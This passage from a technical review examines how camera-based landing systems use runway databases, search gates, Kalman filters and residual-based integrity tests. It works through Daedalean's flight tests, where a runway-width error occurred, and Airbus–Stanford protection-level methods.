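The separation disappears only because the test uses a single point. A heading error moves both ends of the runway by about the same amount. The second runway is 311 pixels to the right at its threshold but 172 at its far end, so its centreline leans 48° from the vertical. The correct runway's centreline is vertical, and a heading error hardly changes that. A Mahalanobis test on all four corners uses this difference, because $S$ then describes how the corners should move together. With eight coordinates, the limit for accepting 99% of correct detections is 20.1.

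Zhang and colleagues' 3° limit would also exclude the second runway's edges, but at short range it would reject the correct runway if the position were wrong by 10 m sideways. That error tilts the predicted centreline by 2.7° at 3,700 m, where the aircraft is 210 m above the runway, and by 13° at 500 m, where it is 42 m above. The angle limit therefore also has to be derived from the pose errors.

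### Using the gate before or after a neural network

The same gate can work with a learned detector, for example by cropping the image before the network processes it. The predicted runway with a 137-pixel margin takes up 335 by 401 pixels. The detectors in Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, take images of 640 by 640 pixels, so the crop fits without shrinking and the threshold keeps its full width of 61 pixels. Shrinking the whole example image to 640 pixels wide would leave the threshold less than 10 pixels wide.

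However, the network cannot find anything outside the crop. If the pose estimate is badly wrong, the crop will not contain the runway, and the network may mistake something else for it. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* describes a hybrid by Sun and colleagues in which a neural network proposes the region and a conventional line detector works inside it. This design does not need a pose estimate to choose the region, but the choice again depends on the network's training data.

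The other way is to run the network on the whole image and apply the gate to its detections. This takes more computation or loses detail, but a strong detection outside the gate can still serve as a warning. The gate could also justify accepting weaker detections inside it, which might help at unfamiliar airports.

Unlike the gate, the highest-score rule in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* chooses a runway by confidence, without using the stored runway coordinates, which enter only at the PnP stage. If the parallel runway in the example had the highest score, PnP would match its corners to the wrong coordinates with small residuals and place the aircraft 230 m from its true position. The study would count this result as safe, because it treats a position error as a failure only above 1,000 m.

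A slight change in the image can also give a different detection the highest score, which makes the computed position jump. The study's mathematical guarantee assumes this does not happen, so the study leaves out changes that shift the image sideways or vertically. A gate would not prevent every jump, but it would limit them to candidates near the prediction. It would not help if the network failed to detect the runway.

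Confidence does have the advantage of not depending on the navigation system. A reasonable way to combine the two is to apply the gate first, compare the remaining candidates by shape and score, and record any strong candidate that the gate excluded.

### Giving the detector's box a margin of its own

Zouzou and colleagues use conformal prediction to bound how far a predicted box might be from the runway's true outline, which a confidence score does not measure. The method uses past errors to set a margin with a statistical guarantee. They compare predicted boxes with true ones on a separate set of calibration images and record how far each side of the true box extends beyond the predicted one. They then enlarge new boxes by a high quantile of those errors. To make the enlarged box contain the whole runway with probability at least $1-\alpha$, they allow each of the four sides a failure rate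 of $\alpha/4$.

They applied this to two detectors trained on 11,546 synthetic images. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the guarantee is 70%, and 74% to 77% of the enlarged boxes contained the runway. The average margin was 7 to 12 pixels per side, depending on the detector and whether the margin grew with the size of the box. The original boxes overlapped the runway well but often cut off part of it. On a version of average precision that requires the box to contain the whole runway, the original boxes scored about 1 out of 100 and the enlarged boxes scored 53 to 57.

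An engineer could compare such a box with the region that the navigation errors allow. If both contain the true runway, they must overlap, so if they don't overlap, at least one of them fails to contain it. The probability of wrongly rejecting a correct detection is then at most the sum of the two failure rates. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and a 99% navigation region, that limit is 31%. The real rate should be much lower, because a box that cuts off one edge of the runway still overlaps the region. Lowering the limit to 2% would require $\alpha = 0.01$, which means larger boxes and at least 399 calibration examples.

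Zouzou and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only if the calibration images resemble the images taken in flight. It may fail at an airport unlike any in the calibration set, which is where the map would be most useful. Each image in their dataset also has only one labeled runway, so the results do not show how the method behaves when the detector has to choose between two.

### A Kalman filter with runway ends from the database

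The calculations so far treat each image separately. A landing system usually combines images over time with a Kalman filter, which predicts the aircraft's state from its motion and then corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The correction is

$$\hat x_{\text{new}} = \hat x + K(z - \hat z), \qquad K = PJ^{\mathsf T}S^{-1}.$$

The gain $K$ is large when the prediction is uncertain and the measurement is precise. It uses the same matrix $S$ as the gate.

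Kraïem, Cassaro and colleagues, in *A vision-based control solution for autonomous approach and landing of an airliner*, presented such a filter at the EuroGNC conference in 2024. Its visual measurement is the runway's centreline. The filter takes the coordinates of the two thresholds from the navigation database and calculates the vectors $a$ and $b$ from the camera to each. Together these define a plane, with the unit normal

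$$n = \frac{a \times b}{\lVert a \times b \rVert}.$$

The line found in the image defines a plane through the camera in the same way. The difference between the normals of the two planes is used to correct the estimated position and orientation. Each normal has three components but only two independent values. Moving the aircraft parallel to the runway leaves the plane unchanged, so the centreline alone does not determine the distance to the threshold.

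Like Zhang and colleagues, the team used conventional image processing. Their method searches for the centreline in a region around the runway, and they tried to keep that region independent of the filter. They set the region at the start from one GPS position, and a tracker then follows its centre through the images, updating it every four frames.

Trackers drift, so the software corrects the tracked region in two ways. It moves the region sideways to centre it on the detected line. It also periodically compares the region with one calculated from the filter's state, and uses the calculated region instead if the two differ too much.

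The team simulated landings of a Boeing 747 on Toulouse's runways 32L and 32R from three starting conditions, using images from Microsoft Flight Simulator 2020. Detection began about 12 km from the threshold. The sideways error averaged zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1 m, while the vertical error averaged 0.8 m with a standard deviation of 0.7 m. In tests under six visual conditions, errors reached nearly 2 m in darker images far from the runway. The aircraft could then touch down off the centreline, typically by less than 3 m on a runway 45 m wide.

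The results are good, but the test conditions were favourable. The initial GPS position was exact, so the first search region was always in the right place. If the system lost the runway, guidance switched to the simulator's true deviations. The tests therefore do not show whether the filter could recover from a misplaced search region or a lost runway.

### How a filter can confirm its own error

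When a filter's estimate determines where the system searches next, a wrong detection can lead to more wrong detections. Suppose a straight road runs parallel to the example runway, 90 m to the right. From 3,700 m away, the road appears 122 pixels from the runway, inside the 137-pixel gate. The detector misses the runway and reports a point on the road, with a stated error of two pixels.

For the horizontal pixel position alone, the prediction has a variance of about 2,086 and the detection a variance of 4, so the gain is $2{,}086/2{,}090 = 0.998$. The filter moves its estimate almost all the way to the road and reduces its standard deviation from 45.7 pixels to 2. If we ignore the uncertainty added by the aircraft's motion, the next gate extends only 8.5 pixels to each side, and the runway is far outside it. Later detections of the road agree closely with the prediction, and the filter's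 standard deviation shrinks further.

The filter's arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that the detection came from the runway is wrong. A two-pixel error describes how precisely the detector located an object, not whether that object was the runway. A test of the runway's full shape might reject the road, but a parallel taxiway with similar edges would be harder to exclude.

Both systems described above contain such a loop. Zhang and colleagues use the map and pose to set the region only in the first few frames, after which each detection sets the region for the next image. In the design of Kraïem and colleagues, the filter could move to another line while the tracker still follows the runway. The comparison would reveal the disagreement, but the software would then move the region to the filter's wrong position. Their simulations used an exact starting position, which made this fault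 unlikely to appear.

One remedy is to stop the gate from shrinking too far. If it stayed at 137 pixels in the example, the runway would remain inside it, 122 pixels from the filter's estimate, and the detector could still find it in a later image. The system should also widen the gate when several images in a row contain no acceptable detection. But a wider gate admits more false candidates, and the safe width may be small near a parallel runway. Another option is to centre the gate on a navigation estimate that never uses the camera, so camera errors cannot affect it, although the estimate's own errors may be larger, particularly if satellite signals are unreliable.

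A periodic search of the whole image can also break the loop if it does not start from the filter's estimate. Hiba and colleagues built a detector that searches this way for the white bars painted at the threshold, using their known sizes and spacing but no position or orientation from the navigation system. It first finds bright four-sided shapes, possibly a hundred of them, and then picks the sequence that best matches the pattern of bars.

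The detector flew on an uncrewed aircraft at Septfonds in France, where white panels had to be laid over the faded markings. It searched full images of 2,048 by 1,536 pixels ten times a second. On the last test day, it followed four approaches from about 600 m and made no false detections between approaches. On images from one approach to Wiener Neustadt in Austria, it first found the bars at 718 m but detected them continuously only from 434 m.

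That range is too short to correct an error at 3,700 m. Hiba and colleagues consider detection beyond 1 km difficult without a good initial guess, and say that existing long-range methods for aircraft images use at least the inertial unit's orientation to choose where to search. A neural network could search the whole image from farther away, but this check would depend on how well the network works at airports outside its training set.

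## Daedalean's landing system and an error in runway width

Daedalean's landing system uses a neural network to search the whole image without a gate and relies on its database mainly for the runway's size. Balduzzi and colleagues described the design, flight tests and hazard analysis in enough detail to trace a wrong runway width from the database to the pilot's display.

The project ran from September 2020 to September 2021 and dealt with light private aircraft landing by day in good visibility. One aim was to find out whether a camera could serve as a backup for GPS.

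Daedalean's landing system is now a historical case. The drone developer Destinus agreed in August 2025 to buy Daedalean for about $225 million, according to AIN's *Drone Developer Destinus Buys Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Daedalean* (2025). The purchase was complete by December, according to ASDNews' *Destinus Completes Acquisition of Daedalean* (2025). Civil work was to continue, while defence uses such as navigation without satellite signals were to advance faster. An undated company description in Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness* lists landing guidance as one function of an evaluation kit. Daedalean's partner Avidyne submitted a product for certification in December 2021, but it detects other aircraft, not runways.

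### From image to position

A camera under the wing takes six images a second, each 4,096 by 3,000 pixels. The detector combines a neural network with a conventional tracker, which follows the box around each runway from image to image. Once the pilot or the flight plan specifies a runway, software triples the size of its box, crops the image to that box and scales the crop to 128 by 128 pixels.

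A second network, the runway extractor, turns this crop into six numbers. Two give the position of the vanishing point, where the runway's sides would meet if they continued to the horizon. The third is the distance in pixels from the vanishing point to the threshold. The other three are angles that describe how the runway lies in the image, including the left-right angle between its sides.

Balduzzi and colleagues chose these numbers over the four corners because trees can hide a corner and a small error in a corner can cause a large error in height. They also wanted features that follow a common standard, so that the network could work at any runway. Four copies of the extractor, trained from different random starting weights, process each crop. The system averages their answers and calculates an uncertainty from each copy's error estimate and the disagreement between copies.

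The pose converter is conventional software that puts the six numbers and the runway's stored width into a fixed formula to get the camera's pose relative to the runway. The six numbers are just enough to determine the pose, leaving none to check the result, whereas four corners would provide spare measurements. A Kalman filter then smooths the result using a model of a normal descent. Between two nautical miles (3.7 km) and 0.3 nautical miles (about 560 m) before the threshold, the pilot sees the deviation from the chosen glide path, much as with an ILS.

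### What each database field does

The database holds four fields for each runway. Its suppliers follow the same data-processing standard as for other aeronautical databases.

| Field | Use | Effect of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Identifies the selected runway | The system may use another runway's data |
| Coordinates of both ends | Match a detected runway to its entry; show whether a runway could be in view | Wrong match, or no match |
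| Width | Sets the scale | Distance, height and sideways offset are all wrong by the same percentage |
| Slope | Corrects the height and the glide path | Height and glide angle are wrong |

Daedalean's system does not use the stored coordinates to calculate the pose. If both stored runway ends were 20 m too far east, it would, unlike a PnP system, still give the correct position relative to the pavement, as long as it matched the right runway. But it depends on the runway's width, which ICAO's catalogue places in a lower integrity class than the threshold position.

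The image shows the aircraft's height above the plane of the runway, so the software needs the stored slope to work out the height above the threshold. If the example runway rises by 1%, its plane, extended back under the aircraft, lies 37 m below threshold level at 3,700 m. Without the correction, an aircraft 210 m above the threshold would appear to be 247 m up, at an angle of 3.8° instead of 3.2°.

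The coordinates also support a plausibility check. A rough pose from GNSS and inertial navigation shows whether the aircraft is within the distances and angles the system was designed for. Combined with the database, the pose shows whether any runway could be in the image. Like any map prior, this check becomes weaker when GNSS fails.

### Why a single camera needs the width

Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline at height $h$, its camera is level and points along the runway, and the threshold is a distance $D$ ahead. Let $W$ be the runway's width, $f$ the focal length in pixels, $\alpha$ the left-right angle and $t$ the distance in pixels from the vanishing point to the threshold.

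A point on the runway's edge at distance $Z$ appears $fW/(2Z)$ pixels to one side of the vanishing point and $fh/Z$ pixels below it. The ratio of the two is $W/(2h)$ at every distance, so the edge forms a straight line in the image, and

$$\tan\frac{\alpha}{2} = \frac{W}{2h}, \qquad t = \frac{fh}{D}.$$

Solving for height and distance gives

$$h = \frac{W}{2\tan(\alpha/2)}, \qquad D = \frac{fh}{t}.$$

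In the example image, $\alpha$ is 12.3° and $t$ is 283 pixels. With a runway width of 45 m, these equations give the correct height of 210 m and distance of 3,700 m. The threshold spans $w = 2t\tan(\alpha/2)$ pixels, so the second equation reduces to the earlier formula $D = fW/w$.

The image supplies only angles and pixel counts, and the runway width is the only length in the equations. If the stored width is 10% too large, the calculated distance and height are also 10% too large. Their ratio, $h/D = t/f$, does not depend on the width, so the camera can measure the aircraft's angle above the threshold without a database, as long as the runway is level.

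### Eighteen approaches in one day

The team tested a prototype on a Cessna 182 on 31 March 2021, with FAA staff on board. The flights included eighteen approaches, not counting the last landing of each flight, at Melbourne, Florida.

| Flight | Approaches | Runway | Length and width | Approaches in training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Sebastian 10 | 975 × 23 m | 25 | Good guidance, with brief losses during deliberate sharp turns |
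| 1 | 4 | Vero Beach 12L | 1,068 × 23 m | None | Good guidance on two, none on two |
| 2 | 3 | Vero Beach 12R | 2,229 × 32 m | None | Guidance on all three; distance and height too low on the first |
| 2 | 7 | Sebastian 23 | 1,226 × 23 m | 2 | Guidance began later as the light faded |

The losses during sharp turns occurred because the onboard computer could run the detector only once every 1.4 seconds, and between runs the software extrapolated the runway's position from the rotation of the image.

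The second flight began shortly before sunset. On the first approach to Sebastian 23, guidance started about 1.4 nautical miles out, and the distance shrank as it grew darker but stayed above one nautical mile. The light was well below the design limits at the final landing in Melbourne, and the detector did not find the runway. The FAA's pilots said they could see the runway in evening conditions when the system did not detect it.

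Five of the seven approaches to the two runways absent from the training data produced guidance, which is encouraging. But both runways are at one airport, on the same coast where the team had collected about 20,000 training images, so the tests provide little evidence about airports with different surroundings.

GPS, with an assumed uncertainty of 10 m, was the only reference for measuring accuracy. The prototype itself used GPS only to help select the runway before the landing began.

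### A slightly wrong width at Vero Beach

On the first approach to runway 12R, the system underestimated the distance to the runway and the height above it, but the glideslope angle stayed within a 0.3° corridor around the GPS value. Balduzzi and colleagues traced the underestimates to the database, which had the runway's width slightly wrong.

The equations above predict this pattern. Suppose the database gave 30 m for this 32 m wide runway. Every computed length would then be multiplied by 30/32, making it 6.25% too small. As in the earlier example, the table uses a 3° path to an aiming point 300 m beyond the threshold.

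| Quantity | True value, far out | Computed | True value, close in | Computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to threshold | 3,700 m | 3,469 m | 556 m | 521 m |
| Height above threshold | 210 m | 197 m | 45 m | 42 m |
| Angle above threshold | 3.2° | 3.2° | 4.6° | 4.6° |

A 231 m shortfall in distance is far larger than the GPS uncertainty, so the flight data could easily reveal it. The shortfall in height is only 13 m at the start and 3 m at the end, so GPS is much weaker evidence for it.

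The displayed glideslope deviation changes slightly, because the system measures it from a point 1,000 m beyond the threshold, and that fixed length does not shrink with the rest. On a 3° path to that point, the computed angle would be 0.04° too low at 2 nautical miles and 0.12° too low at 0.3 nautical miles, both within the 0.3° corridor. A pilot who followed the display would fly slightly too high.

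A width that is too large causes the opposite error, which is more dangerous. If the width were entered as 34 m, the system would display a height of 60 m when the true height was 56 m.

The pilot cannot see either error on the display. The system draws the runway's outline over the camera image using the six image numbers, which a wrong width does not affect, so the outline still fits the runway when the distance is wrong. The stated uncertainty does not reveal the error either, because the converter derives it from the uncertainty of the same six numbers.

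The aircraft's own movement could reveal the error. If inertial navigation shows that the aircraft has flown a distance $s$ towards the runway between two images, in which the threshold spans $w_1$ and then $w_2$ pixels, the width is

$$W = \frac{s}{f/w_1 - f/w_2}.$$

With the example camera, the threshold of a 32 m runway spans 43.2 pixels at 3,700 m and 59.3 pixels at 2,700 m, and these two measurements give the correct width. But an error of one pixel in the first measurement changes the result to 35 m, a larger error than the one we want to find. An error of 0.2 pixels changes the result by less than 2%, so the method would need sub-pixel measurements or an average over many images. Balduzzi and colleagues suggest that later versions might estimate width and slope with onboard sensors instead of the database.

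### A parallel runway, and a river with two bridges

On two of the four approaches to runway 12L, the camera picked up the parallel runway first. The detector reported several runways, and the system never established a track on the correct one. Its uncertainty was very high, so it gave no guidance. This was safe, but the pilot had to land without the system's help.

Even with both runways in the database, the system still had to decide which entry belonged to which detection. The designers leave that choice to the pilot or another system. In a production version for pilots, the display would show all the detections and the pilot would confirm one.

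A wrong match would also have produced a wrong width. Suppose the system had tracked 12R, which is 32 m wide, while using the 23 m stored for 12L. Its distance estimates would all be 28% too short, so an aircraft 3,700 m from the threshold would appear to be 2,659 m away. The angle above the threshold would still look normal, but it would be for the wrong runway.

The other false detection happened while the aircraft was cruising between airports. The system briefly tracked a river crossed by two bridges, which looked like a runway with a threshold and a far end.

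In their hazard analysis, Balduzzi and colleagues define a false positive as a track on something that is not a runway. They argue that matching against the database confines such tracks to objects close to a real runway. The river contradicts the literal claim unless it was near a runway. But the prototype was incomplete during the flights, because the team had switched off the monitor for unsuitable inputs, which includes the check on whether a runway could be in view. The claim might hold for the finished design, in which the pilot could select only tracks that match a runway.

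Even then, how close an object must be to the predicted threshold depends on the accuracy of the aircraft's pose. With the errors assumed for the search gate, 0.5° in pitch and 10 m in height, the gate extends 137 pixels above and below the predicted threshold. The threshold is 3.7 km away, but on flat ground the gate would include objects between about 2.5 and 7.2 km ahead of the aircraft. A river on the approach path could easily lie within it. The river's shape might distinguish it from a runway, but the detector would again have to judge that shape.

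The database can therefore exclude false detections far from any airport, as long as the system has a reasonable position estimate from another source. It helps much less near the runway, where taxiways, roads and parallel runways lie close together.

### How the hazard analysis treats a wrong width

Balduzzi and colleagues classify wrong landing guidance without a warning as "major" when the system only advises a pilot, and as "catastrophic" when the aircraft is autonomous, because it could then fly into the ground. If the system detects the error and raises an alert, they classify the failure as "minor" in both cases. For autonomous use, they call for an independent cross-check against other sensors.

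They also draw a fault tree, a diagram of the events that can lead to a failure, for the case where the system gives wrong guidance and the pilot gets no warning. One cause in the tree is incorrect runway dimensions from the database. Others include locking onto the wrong runway, locking onto something that is not a runway, and a wrong selection by the crew. The tree also includes the loss of the function that should warn the crew. The error at Vero Beach belongs in this tree, and the prototype had no working monitor at the time.

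A working monitor might not have helped, however. The planned monitoring covers the sensors, image quality, system health, data integrity, the uncertainty of the system's estimates and the aircraft's position relative to the runway. A width that was wrong from the start may not trigger any of these checks, even the one for data integrity. Multiplying the probability of a wrong width by the probability that the monitor fails would therefore understate the risk, because the monitor can miss this error while working correctly.

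The "major" classification is based partly on the expectation that pilots will look outside, notice erratic behaviour and correct the approach. A wrong width, however, produces steady guidance. The classification still seems reasonable for a small width error, because a pilot in daylight can land safely when the distance is off by 6% and the angle is nearly right. An autonomous aircraft has no pilot to correct the approach, and it may use the computed height to decide when to abandon the landing.

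Balduzzi and colleagues' analysis of autonomous use, which they include only as an example, has another weakness in the assurance level it gives runway detection. Aviation assigns functions a development assurance level from A, the strictest, to E. The analysis raises guidance and monitoring to level A but leaves runway detection at D. A detector that identifies the wrong object as the runway can cause the catastrophic failure, so the design would depend heavily on the independent cross-check. The FAA has continued to study machine learning at level A in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026).

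### What still depended on the training airports

The team trained and validated the extractor on more than 200,000 labelled real images from 14 airports and 30,000 synthetic ones. The training set in *Keyline Detection with YOLO* is much smaller, with 6,730 images, but covers 95 airports.

Balduzzi and colleagues give sample results after 275 passes through the training data. The table shows median errors and how often the true threshold distance lay within one stated standard deviation of the estimate. That share should be about 68%.

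| Validation images | Vertical error of vanishing point | Error in threshold distance | Within one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images from training approaches | 1.6 pixels | 1.6 pixels | 76% |
| New approaches at Brno, a training airport | 6.2 pixels | 5.8 pixels | 28% |
| Runways absent from training | 16.8 pixels | 17.3 pixels | 27% |

The median errors were about ten times larger on unfamiliar runways than on images close to the training data. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the network had memorised some aspects of its training runways and needed further development. Familiarity with an airport was not the only factor, because the errors at Brno were also well above those in the first row.

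In each row, the two errors are nearly equal. This suggests that the network located the threshold fairly well but misplaced the vanishing point, which has no visible mark in the image.

These learned errors can be larger than the error from the database. The median error in the left-right angle was 1.7° on unfamiliar runways. In the example image, where the correct angle is 12.3°, an error of that size would change the computed height by 12% to 16%, about twice the effect of storing 30 m for a 32 m runway. Unlike the width error, this error would vary from image to image, so the filter could remove some of it, though a steady bias would remain.

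The system withheld guidance on two approaches to runway 12L because its uncertainty was high. But on unfamiliar runways its uncertainty estimates were usually too low, so the same safeguard could fail where it is most needed. The calculated performance guarantee doesn't rule this out, because the team left out one runway with strongly biased errors.

Public accounts of the project were more positive. A summary on AVweb (2022) describes the system's performance as robust and says it identified both trained and untrained runways. That is true of most of the flights, but the summary omits the two failed approaches to 12L and the larger errors on unfamiliar runways.

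The database removed one important dependence on the training airports. A network trained to output distance in metres would have to infer the runway's width from its appearance, and the team's data had a gap for runways wider than 50 m. With a stored width, the same formula gives the correct scale for a 60 m runway without any training images of one. The slope correction works the same way. But the system still relied on trained networks to find the runway, measure its shape and estimate the uncertainty, and a correct width does not fix errors in the measured shape.

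## Runway corners as surveyed reference points: the Airbus and Stanford work

Daedalean's system uses little more than the runway's width from its database. Airbus and Stanford University have worked on systems that use the surveyed position of every runway corner. The extra measurements let these systems check their own results.

Airbus's work goes back to Wayfinder, a project that developed machine-learning software for autonomous flight at Acubed, the company's innovation centre in California. In 2020 Airbus completed a test programme in which an A350-1000 airliner took off and landed automatically using onboard cameras. Acubed has since worked with Stanford researchers on how an aircraft could detect in flight that a camera-based estimate is wrong.

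### From corner pixels to a pose

A neural network outputs a pixel position for each runway corner, together with a covariance that describes how uncertain that position is. The map supplies the corner's latitude, longitude and elevation. PnP then finds the pose that brings the projected map corners closest to the detected ones:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \big(y_k - \pi(\xi_k, \beta)\big)^{\mathsf T}\, \Sigma_k^{-1}\, \big(y_k - \pi(\xi_k, \beta)\big).$$

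Here $y_k$ is the detected position of keypoint $k$, $\Sigma_k$ is its covariance and $\xi_k$ is its surveyed position. $\pi$ is the projection from the worked example, and $\beta$ is the pose. The factor $\Sigma_k^{-1}$ gives a corner with a standard deviation of three pixels one ninth the weight of a corner with a standard deviation of one pixel.

The same calculation also gives the pose's uncertainty. The pose covariance is approximately $(J^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}J)^{-1}$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of all the pixel positions with respect to the pose and $\Sigma$ combines the keypoint covariances. In the Airbus system that Klushyn and colleagues describe, a Kalman filter combines the resulting position and covariance with data from other navigation sensors. If the stated covariance is too small, the filter gives the camera too much weight.

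### A fault test borrowed from satellite navigation

A GNSS receiver usually picks up signals from more satellites than it needs to calculate its position. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) uses the extra signals to check whether all the measurements agree. If one satellite's clock has jumped, no single position fits all the measurements well.

Valentin, Katz and colleagues applied this test to runway keypoints in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*. Keypoints take the place of satellites, and a fault is an error outside the network's stated noise, such as a misidentified corner. Let $r^2$ be the value of the weighted sum above at the best-fitting pose. If the keypoint errors are normally distributed with the stated covariances,

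$$r^2 \sim \chi^2_{2n-m},$$

where $n$ is the number of keypoints and $m$ the number of unknowns. The chi-squared distribution describes a sum of squared standard normal errors, and its subscript, the degrees of freedom, counts the spare measurements. With four corners and the full pose to estimate, $m = 6$ and two measurements are spare. If another sensor supplies the orientation, $m = 3$ and five are spare.

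The system raises an alarm if $r$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, which the designer sets according to the acceptable rate of false alarms. For a rate of one in 100,000 and two spare measurements, $\tau = 4.8$.

In the running example, the 45 m wide runway is 3,700 m away. Suppose each pixel coordinate has a standard deviation of one pixel, and the network places one far corner 10 pixels too far out. Even the best-fitting pose leaves $r = 6.8$, so the test raises an alarm. The same error at a near corner leaves only $r = 1.9$ and passes the test, although PnP places the aircraft about 490 m too close to the runway. The near corners largely determine the computed distance. The fit therefore adjusts to them, leaving a disagreement of only a few pixels at the far end.

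### How large an undetected error could be

Because the test can miss a 490 m error, the system also needs a bound on the error that might remain after the test passes. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* introduced a method for calculating this bound in August 2026. The bound, called a protection level, limits the position error with a stated probability even if a fault goes undetected. The system compares it with an alert limit, the largest error that is safe for the operation, and declares itself unavailable if the protection level is larger.

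For each direction $j$, the bound is

$$\mathrm{PL}_j = g_j\,\lambda + k\,\sigma_j.$$

The first term covers an undetected fault in any one keypoint. The factor $g_j$ is the most metres such a fault can move the position estimate per unit of residual it leaves. The factor $\lambda$ is the size of residual shift that the test has only an acceptably small probability of missing. The second term covers ordinary noise. Here $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the position estimate, and $k$ depends on the acceptable risk.

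The Stanford and Acubed team applied the method to a simulated runway 50 m wide and 3 km long. They used independent errors of one pixel, false-alarm and integrity risks of one in 100,000, and a fault probability of one in 10,000 for each keypoint. The results come from simulated geometry, without real images, a neural network or flights.

| Keypoints | Distance to threshold | Estimated quantities | Along-track protection level |
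|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 km | Position and orientation | Over 400 m |
| 20 | 1 km | Position and orientation | About 32 m |
| 30 | 1 km | Position and orientation | Below 26 m |
| 4 | 2 km | Position and orientation | Over 700 m |
| 4 | 2 km | Position only | Below 140 m |

A short calculation explains the 400 m. If one near corner may be wrong, the distance estimate depends on the width of the runway's far end, which spans 92 pixels. One metre of distance changes that width by 0.023 pixels, so ordinary pixel noise corresponds to about 61 m. Multiplying this by $\lambda$, which is about 7 with the team's settings, gives nearly 430 m, and the noise term adds about 18 m. Extra keypoints help so much because the estimate then no longer depends on the far end when one near corner is in doubt.

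Estimating orientation as well as position makes the protection levels about ten times larger, according to the study, though the ratio is nearer five for along-track distance at 2 km. Estimating only position reduces the sideways and vertical levels from between 24 and 52 m to between about 2.5 and 6 m. However, this case treats the orientation from the other sensor as exact, and no inertial system measures orientation exactly.

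The assumed fault probabilities are another weak point. Satellite operators have long records of satellite faults, but the team acknowledge that no comparable statistics exist for neural-network keypoints. They assume that faults at different corners are independent, which makes two simultaneous faults very rare. But a network that mistakes a shoulder for the runway edge misplaces both corners on that side. When the orientation is unknown, four corners are too few for the method to monitor two simultaneous faults. If such mistakes happened once in 100,000 images, they alone could use up the whole integrity budget.

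In 2023, Santa Cruz and Shoukry proposed a bound that needs no fault probabilities. The guarantee holds only if nothing else in view looks like the runway, so it would fail with a parallel runway in view. They tested the method in a laboratory on a target 0.2 m wide and 0.3 m long, with the camera less than two metres away along the runway axis. Preparing the filters for that small range of positions took about nine hours. Their work showed that known runway geometry can give a strict bound, but not that the method would work at the scale of an airport.

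### Map errors that leave no residual

The protection-level study treats the surveyed positions as known and does not test map errors. The results in this part and the next three therefore come from applying the projection formula to the running example.

If every mapped corner has the same shift, PnP shifts the estimated camera position equally, so the error leaves no residual. The position relative to the visible runway is still right, so guidance to that runway would work.

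An error in scale also leaves no residual, but it affects guidance. If the stored runway were 10% too long and 10% too wide, PnP would place the aircraft 4,070 m from the threshold when the true distance is 3,700 m.

Rotation errors in the stored runway also cancel. Suppose the stored far threshold is 20 m too far east and software calculates the corners from the two thresholds. The stored runway then points 0.38° too far east, and PnP places the aircraft 25 m too far west, with the wrong heading but the right position relative to the runway. If the map omits a steady 1% upward slope, the stored runway is tilted relative to the real one, and PnP returns a pitch error of 0.57° and a height 37 m too great. Daedalean's system would make the same height error without its slope correction.

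The four runway corners have twelve coordinates, and each could be wrong by any amount. To first order, only two independent combinations of these twelve errors leave a residual, because there are only two spare measurements. One combination compares the widths of the runway's two ends, and the other compares their sideways tilt.

Corners calculated from ARINC 424 records can reveal even less, because they come from only two threshold positions and a width. Errors in these values can shift, turn, tilt or rescale the runway, or change its ratio of width to length, but only a wrong ratio leaves a residual.

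### Map errors that leave too small a residual

A residual is useful only if it stands out from the noise. The table gives $r$ for several map errors at 3,700 m, assuming the network makes no error. The alarm threshold is 4.8 for one-pixel noise and an unknown orientation.

| Error in the stored runway | Residual $r$ | Computed position relative to the real runway |
|---|---|---|
| All corners 20 m too far east | 0 | Correct |
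| Length and width both 10% too large | 0 | 370 m too far back, 21 m too high |
| 1% upward slope left out | 0 | 37 m too high |
| Width 10% too large, length correct | 1.0 | 400 m too far back, 36 m too high |
| Near corners stored 300 m before the threshold | 1.0 | 280 m too far back, 13 m too low |
| One near corner 5 m too far out | 1.3 | 375 m too far back |
| One far corner 5 m too far out | 2.5 | 70 m too far back |

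None of these errors would trigger an alarm. The error in the fifth row could occur at a runway with a displaced threshold, if the map stores the start of the pavement but the network finds the threshold. That 280 m error would leave a smaller residual than ordinary noise often does.

Flying closer does not always make an error easier to detect. At 1,000 m, the residual from the misplaced near corner falls slightly, to 1.1, because the near corners have even more influence on the fit. The wrong width leaves a residual of 2.9, still below the threshold, and the computed distance is about 100 m too large.

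Taking the camera's orientation from inertial navigation makes the test stronger. If the estimated position is too far back, the fit can no longer adjust the pitch to keep both ends of the runway at the right height in the image. At 1,000 m, the 10% width error then leaves $r = 8.1$, which is above the threshold of 5.6 for five spare measurements, so the test would raise an alarm. Rotation and slope errors also leave residuals, but a uniform shift or a change of scale still leaves none.

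This improvement requires an accurate pitch. When PnP also solves for pitch, a change of only 0.1° compensates for the width error at 1,000 m. The combined error of the inertial system and the camera's mounting angle would therefore have to be well under 0.1°. With the half-degree error assumed for the search gate, the system could not distinguish a wrong width from a wrong pitch.

A designer could also include map errors among the faults that the protection level covers. If the stored width might be wrong, the ratio $g$ at 1,000 m is about 34 m of distance error per unit of residual. Multiplying by a $\lambda$ of 7 gives a protection level of roughly 240 m, before adding noise. This bound is loose, but it accurately reflects what four corners can detect. For a scale error, $g$ is infinite because the distance can change without producing any residual, so the designer would need another source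 of distance to limit that error.

### Painted markings as extra keypoints

More keypoints would reduce the protection levels and expose more map errors. In the simulation, the extra points lie along the runway's edges, but a plain edge has no identifiable points between its ends, so a real system would need other features. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* suggests threshold markings and the angles of lines.

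Aiming-point markings are a natural choice because they lie 300 m beyond the threshold and have sharp corners. If the outer edges of the two rectangles are 30 m apart and the system uses one point on each, this extra pair would reduce the along-track protection level in the simulated case at 1 km from over 400 m to roughly 50 m. The markings still give a good distance estimate if one runway corner is faulty.

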